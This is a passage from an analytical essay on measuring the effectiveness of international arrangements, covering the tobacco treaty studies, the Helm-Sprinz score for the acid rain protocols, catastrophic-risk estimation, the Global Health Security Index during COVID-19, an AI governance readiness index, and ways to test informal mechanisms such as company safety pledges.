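Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, looked for an effect on smoking itself, using yearly cigarette consumption figures from 71 countries going back to 1970. Consumption per adult had been falling worldwide since about 1985, so a further fall after the convention was adopted in 2003 would not show that the convention had caused it. They therefore tested whether consumption fell faster after 2003 than before.

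Two methods were used to estimate what cigarette consumption would have been without the treaty. The first, an interrupted time series, extended the trend from before the treaty and checked whether actual consumption departed from it. The second predicted each country's consumption from its economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development, using the relationships that held before 2003. Neither method showed that the treaty had sped up the global decline. In 2008 actual consumption was 150 cigarettes per adult above the second method's prediction, well within the margin of error of 364. Given that margin, the treaty could still have reduced consumption by about 200 cigarettes per adult a year.

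The global average also hid two opposite changes. By 2013, adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while adults in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that tobacco companies may have moved their marketing to countries with weaker rules. If so, the treaty shifted some of the harm to poorer countries. Rising incomes, which make cigarettes more affordable, could also explain the increase.

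*Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues, 2024), a later study, reached a more favourable result. It covered smokers under 25 and people who quit between 45 and 59 in 170 countries, excluding China. Ten years after ratification, there were 24 million fewer young smokers than earlier trends implied, although the uncertainty range was 0.4 to 47.6 million. The decline was steepest in the 23 countries that also raised tobacco taxes substantially.

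Hoffman and colleagues got the same time-series result without China, so leaving China out can't fully explain the disagreement. The choice of outcome probably matters more, since a treaty could discourage teenagers from starting without changing how much established smokers consume. The two teams also disagree about high-income countries, where Hoffman and colleagues found the largest gains but Paraje and colleagues found that the decline in smoking among the young slowed after ratification. The treaty's effect is still uncertain, even though smoking kills about 7 million people a year and governments have tracked it for decades.

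### A score between zero and one

A government may also want to know whether a treaty helped enough. Helm and Sprinz (1999) devised a score that covers both questions and applied it to two agreements on acid rain in Europe. The 1985 Helsinki Protocol required members to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30% between 1980 and 1993. The 1988 Sofia Protocol required them to keep their 1994 nitrogen oxide emissions at or below 1987 levels.

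The score uses three percentages. AP, for actual performance, is the cut in emissions that countries made. NR is the no-regime counterfactual, the cut they would have made without the agreement. CO is the collective optimum, the cut they would have made under a perfect agreement. The most an agreement could add is CO − NR, and what it did add is AP − NR. Dividing the actual gain by the possible gain gives the score:

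E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

Helm and Sprinz give an agreement that changed nothing a score of 0 and a perfect one a score of 1. They did not use the treaty's own target as the optimum, because negotiators could then earn a perfect score by choosing an easy target. Downs and his colleagues saw the same weakness in measuring compliance.

The optimum comes from weighing costs against damage. Suppose a tonne of sulphur does 1,000 euros of damage wherever it lands, and 30% of a country's sulphur lands at home while the rest lands on its neighbours. A self-interested government will pay up to 300 euros to avoid emitting a tonne, which is the damage its own people suffer. Under a perfect agreement it would pay up to 1,000 euros. NR is the cut in emissions when every government counts only the damage to its own people, and CO is the cut when each counts the damage to everyone.

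To estimate NR, research teams in ten countries interviewed senior experts from government, environmental groups and universities. A specialist with long experience of the agreements answered the same questions for every country, and Helm and Sprinz averaged any answers that differed. For nitrogen oxides they had only the specialist's estimates, so those results are weaker. They then used NR and data on the cost of cutting emissions to work out how highly each government valued cleaner air, and calculated CO from that, so an error in the interviews affects both ends of the scale.

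| Case | Cut without the agreement (NR) | Actual cut (AP) | Best joint cut (CO) | Score (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, sulphur | 65% | 66% | 80% | 0.08 |
| Hungary, sulphur | 32% | 54% | 67% | 0.62 |
| All countries, sulphur | 41% | 49% | 62% | 0.39 |
| All countries, nitrogen oxides | 11% | 14% | 21% | 0.31 |

(The published scores differ slightly from what these rounded percentages give.)

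France cut its sulphur emissions by more than Hungary did but scored far lower. The experts thought France would have cut 65% anyway, probably because it was replacing coal and oil with nuclear power, so the agreement added about 1 percentage point out of a possible 15. In Hungary it added 22 out of a possible 35. A ranking by emissions alone would have credited the agreement with cuts that France would probably have made without it.

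The scores depend heavily on the estimates behind them. If France would have cut only 60% without the agreement, its score would be 0.30 instead of 0.08. For nitrogen oxides in Italy, NR and CO were so close together that an error of one percentage point could change the score by more than the full range of the scale. The scores also depend on Helm and Sprinz's assumption that each extra tonne of pollution does more damage than the one before. If every tonne did equal damage, the overall scores would drop to 0.24 for sulphur and 0.11 for nitrogen oxides.

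### Is a faulty measure better than none?

The political scientist Oran Young criticised the method in 2001. He argued that a model of selfish governments assumes no cooperation without a treaty, and so exaggerates what the treaty achieved. Such a model can also have several possible results, with no way to tell which would have occurred. The optimum is also open to dispute, and it leaves out side effects, so an agreement could score well on pollution while doing more harm than good overall.

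Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal replied in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (2003) that the experts knew how much countries already cooperated and took it into account. They accepted that models often fail to predict exact results. For example, in experiments where each player can keep some money or put it into a shared pot, models predict that selfish players will contribute nothing, yet people typically contribute 40% to 60% of their money in a single round. Even so, the three argued that a rough estimate of NR can show whether an agreement is getting better or worse.

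The formula supports them on this point. If AP rises while NR and CO stay the same, the score rises by the increase in AP divided by CO − NR, which is positive whatever the true value of NR, as long as it is below CO. The argument does not work for comparisons between countries. If France would have cut 55% without the agreement and Hungary 47%, and the optimum stayed the same, France would score 0.44 and Hungary 0.35, which reverses their order. Errors of 10 and 15 points are quite possible when the estimates come from a handful of interviews.

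Young (2003), in *Determining Regime Effectiveness*, still did not accept that a faulty measure is better than none. In *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution* (2003), Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal called their method imperfect, but took Young to regard it as fundamentally flawed. They also said that most alternatives assess only whether an agreement made a difference, not how much of the problem remains. Young's argument about rankings is the stronger one. The formula is still useful because it requires anyone who claims that an arrangement works to state what would have happened without it and what the best possible result would be.

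### Eighty years without a disaster

The score can be adapted to a rare catastrophe by replacing cuts in emissions with reductions in yearly risk. In an invented example, the risk is 1% a year without an arrangement, 0.7% with it and 0.2% with the best possible one. The arrangement removes 0.3 percentage points out of a possible 0.8, so E = 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, close to the score for sulphur.

The yearly risk of a catastrophe is hard to estimate. Suppose 80 years pass without one, about as long as the world has gone without a nuclear attack. The probability of this is about 45% (0.99^80) if the yearly risk is 1%, and about 57% (0.993^80) if it is 0.7%. Someone who began by thinking the two risks equally likely should now give the lower one a 56% chance. They would need about 760 years without a catastrophe to favour the lower risk by ten to one.

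A catastrophe would not settle the question either. If one came in the 81st year, the whole record would favor an annual risk of 1% over one of 0.7% by only about 1.1 to 1. That would barely support the conclusion that the arrangement had been useless, though the public would probably draw it.

Extinction risks raise a further problem, which philosophers call observer selection. If 1,000 worlds each faced a 1% yearly risk of extinction and another 1,000 faced a 0.7% risk, about 450 of the first group and 570 of the second would survive 80 years. People in every surviving world would see the same record of 80 years without extinction, because nobody would be left in the other worlds to report a different one.

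In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this effect makes people underestimate such risks, and named it the "anthropic shadow". The philosopher Teruji Thomas has since argued that it doesn't bias estimates in this way. One reason to agree is that more worlds survive when the risk is low, so being alive is still some evidence of low risk. The dispute hardly matters in the 80-year example, because the record is weak evidence even without the shadow. It matters more for asteroids and eruptions, where people are reassured by a record hundreds of thousands of years long. For asteroids, the Moon's craters can be used to avoid the problem, because they would be there whether or not anyone on Earth had survived.

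Most global catastrophes would leave plenty of observers. If a pandemic killed 10% of the world's population, the other 90% would know about it.

### Near misses, exercises and expert estimates

Catastrophes are too rare to count, so researchers look for related events that happen more often, such as false alarms of a nuclear attack. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The yearly risk of war from such alarms is the number of alarms a year multiplied by the chance that one of them leads to war. If there is one alarm every four years and each has a 1 in 25 chance of leading to war, the risk is 1% a year.

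Researchers can count the alarms, but they have to guess the 1 in 25 figure. The count also depends on which incidents they include. A 2014 report from the think tank Chatham House examined 13 cases in which nuclear weapons came close to use, while a 2018 paper by Seth Baum and two colleagues listed 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war. A rise in reported near misses can also mean that people have become more willing to report them.

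Near misses are more useful for finding particular faults than for measuring the total risk. In November 1979 a training program ran by mistake on an American warning system, which then falsely showed a large Soviet attack. The military later built a separate site for testing. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false alarms, which the test site could not have prevented.

Exercises provide evidence about outcomes because they show what people do in a simulated crisis. Organisers could also run something close to an experiment by giving 20 teams an agreed procedure for reporting an outbreak and letting another 20 improvise. If 14 teams with the procedure report within a day and only 8 of the others do, the procedure probably helps. Governments rarely run exercises this way. Most involve a single group and a single scenario, and the participants know that no lives are at risk. The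 scenario may also differ from the crisis that follows, as with Exercise Cygnus, which simulated influenza a few years before COVID-19.

Researchers can also ask experts for the missing probabilities, as Helm and Sprinz did for pollution, but experts agree less about catastrophes. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on short-term questions, put it at 1%. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap, and nobody can check the forecasts in time to learn which group to trust.

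Experts who disagree about the size of a risk may still agree on how an arrangement affects it. Someone who thinks all three yearly probabilities in the example are ten times too high will also calculate a score of 0.375, because the score depends only on the ratios between them. But the benefit is then ten times smaller, which matters a great deal to a government deciding what to spend. Interviewers should therefore ask for the probabilities with and without the arrangement, and report both.

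### Checklists and conditions

Evaluators can also look for known weaknesses before they cause harm. IRGC lists 23 common deficits in how organisations handle risk, 10 in assessing it and 13 in managing it. They include missing early warnings, ignoring side effects and dividing responsibility among bodies that don't work together. During the BSE crisis, for example, Britain's health department and agriculture ministry communicated slowly or not at all. By 2001 BSE had cost the government £4.4 billion.

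A checklist takes few resources, and officials can use it on their own department. But this one is drawn largely from cases that went wrong. If responsibility was divided in eight out of ten failures and also in eight out of ten successes, dividing it would not explain the failures. The list also doesn't weight the deficits, even though an organisation with five deficits may be safer than one with a single serious deficit. IRGC warns that no checklist can complete the work of assessing potential surprises.

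Fisher and Sandberg (2022), in *A safe governance space for humanity*, start from theory instead. They describe the world as a complex adaptive network, in which many connected parts respond to one another and a small change can spread suddenly through the whole. A bank failure that becomes a financial crisis is one example. They derive five conditions that governance of global catastrophic risks must meet:

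- Recognition: those in charge accept that they cannot fully predict or control the system.
- Flexibility and speed: they can change course quickly when it changes.
- Integrated monitoring and action: they watch its main features and act on what they see.
- Cooperation and coordination: people, groups and countries work together.
- Resilience and preparedness: society has invested in advance in coping with sudden change.

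Fisher and Sandberg rated 14 proposed approaches to governance against these conditions and concluded that three met all of them, including one in which planners map several possible courses of action and agree in advance when to switch between them. They argue that most, if not all, current systems fail and that relying on strengthening the existing global system is dangerous.

These ratings measure how well each proposal fits the theory, not how well it works. Nobody has shown that arrangements that meet all five conditions reduce risk more than those that meet three. The conditions do seem sensible, and some successful arrangements meet several of them. The Montreal Protocol, for example, let members tighten its limits quickly as the science changed. But the conditions suit some hazards better than others. An asteroid's path is highly predictable, and Fisher and Sandberg's table leaves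 asteroid impacts blank for two of the five features of a complex network.

### How a preparedness index fared against COVID-19

Indices go further than checklists by turning a country's capacities into a number. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, rated countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, among other things. The COVID-19 pandemic tested those ratings unusually soon after they were published.

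The index did badly at first. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' deaths per million people up to July 2020 with their ratings on the index and on the Joint External Evaluation, a WHO process in which outside experts assess a country's health defences. If preparation saves lives, the correlation between ratings and deaths, which can run from −1 to 1, should be clearly negative. It was 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the WHO evaluation, so countries with better ratings tended, if anything, to have more deaths. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, which shows that two measures can agree closely even when neither predicts lower death rates.

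*Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reports that most published tests concluded that the Global Health Security Index (GHSI) had failed. But the result depended on when researchers measured it. For major European Union countries and Britain, Goldschmidt (2022) found in *The Global Health Security Index* that the correlation between ratings and death rates was 0.52 early in the pandemic. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that higher-rated countries tended to have lower death rates, as the index's designers would have hoped.

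The early results could have arisen because countries with good laboratories found and recorded more of their COVID-19 deaths, and because rich countries tend to have older populations and the disease mostly killed the old. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the index, adjusted for both and found that countries with better ratings had lower excess mortality. The index therefore seems to have measured something real, though wealth may account for part of the relationship. It did not measure whether leaders would use their country's capacities, which may be why the United States and Britain did so much worse than their rankings suggested.

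### What an AI readiness index measures

AI governance now has a similar index. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how ready 24 countries are to deal with risks from the most capable AI systems. The conference is an organisation based in Beijing, and the report's contributors include staff of companies that develop AI models, such as Alibaba Cloud and Baidu. Researchers searched public sources for 130 facts about each country, such as whether it has a law on AI incidents or has tested its emergency plans. They used them to place the country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators.

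About two thirds of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for setting and updating standards. Only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses, and fewer than 30% had them for exchanging warnings across borders and holding joint exercises. These results fit the pattern in other fields, where work on paper is further along than practical preparation for an emergency.

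The index mostly measures outputs and some outcomes. It gives extra credit for evidence of action, so it is harder to score well with unused laws. But on controls over deployment, a country can reach the top two tiers only if an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, so a country where no system had needed restricting would rank lower. The researchers relied on public information and note that failing to find an arrangement does not prove that it doesn't exist.

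A larger problem is that the averages count every country equally. Most of the leading developers work in the United States and China, so if those two countries were badly prepared, the world could be in serious danger even with the other 22 fully prepared. The World Internet Conference sensibly publishes no overall scores or rankings. It also leaves out military AI.

An index may become less accurate once governments care about it. Fisher and Sandberg cite Goodhart's law, which holds that an indicator loses much of its value when it becomes a target. A ministry that wants a better rating can publish guidance and appoint a coordinator within months, whereas developing and testing an emergency response takes years.

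### Legitimacy and fairness

An arrangement that reduces a risk can still be wrong. A world government that watched every laboratory and every home might bring the risk of engineered pandemics close to the minimum and score almost 1, but most people would reject it. An arrangement's legitimacy depends on whether those who make the rules have the right to make them, and its fairness depends on how it divides burdens and benefits.

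In 2006, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed three main tests of legitimacy for global institutions. An institution should not violate basic human rights, should do better than feasible alternatives, and should follow its own stated procedures and goals. On their account, effectiveness is only one part of legitimacy.

The score E adds all countries together, so fairness has to be measured separately. Suppose two plans each reduce a yearly risk from 1% to 0.7% and each cost $30 billion. They get the same score even if countries pay in proportion to their income under one plan, while countries with a tenth of the world's income pay half the bill under the other. IRGC counts failure to examine how costs and benefits are distributed as a separate deficit. Hovi and colleagues think the logic of their method could extend to other standards, such as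 equity.

Unfair arrangements sometimes fail because they are unfair, as when Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples, but they can also work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to have them, yet it may have prevented some of those other members from building the bomb. A combined score for effectiveness and fairness would hide cases like this, so evaluators should report the two separately.

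### Testing informal mechanisms

Informal mechanisms are harder to evaluate than treaties because they often have no start date, member list or required reports. The tobacco study suggests a way to deal with the missing date. Hoffman and colleagues tested for a change from 1999, when negotiations began and officials started to influence one another; from 2003, when governments adopted the text; and from the year the treaty became binding in each country. Someone studying a pledge or a norm can likewise look for a change when people began to discuss it, when they announced it and when a large funder or customer began to insist on it.

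| Mechanism | What to observe | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | Safety tests, and launches that the company delayed | The same company earlier, and companies that did not sign |
| DNA screening | Share of disguised test orders that suppliers refuse | Members and non-members, before and after joining |
| Research moratorium | Grants, experiments and papers | Similar research without a moratorium |
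| Norm against a weapon | Private records of the options leaders considered | Decisions from before the norm developed |
| Warning or advice | Whether recipients acted, and how soon | Similar warnings with no agreed recipient |

DNA screening is the easiest of these to test, because researchers can send suppliers as many disguised orders as they can afford. Suppose suppliers that join a screening group refuse 50% of test orders before joining and 65% afterwards, while suppliers that stay out go from 25% to 30% over the same period. The group's effect is then about 10 percentage points, the members' gain of 15 minus the non-members' gain of 5. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the members would otherwise have improved at the same rate as the rest, which is doubtful if companies join just when they have decided to take screening seriously. Hoffman and colleagues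 note that a review of all quantitative evaluations of international laws found only one, a study of tax treaties, that used a quasi-experimental method of this sort.

The best evidence that a pledge changed a company's conduct is a decision that cost it money. A published safety framework is only an output, and the company might have run the same tests without it. If the company's records show that it delayed a profitable model because of the framework, while a competitor without one released a similar model, the framework probably changed its conduct. Outsiders rarely see such records, but the auditors whom AI companies have promised to hire could provide this evidence.

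Statistics are of little use for judging the effect of the nuclear taboo, because it concerns very few decisions by very few people. Historians can instead trace each decision through private documents, as Tannenwald did, and ask what the record would look like if the norm had played no part. This method depends on which documents survive and on how honestly officials wrote them. It also takes decades, because governments usually keep the most revealing papers secret for that long.
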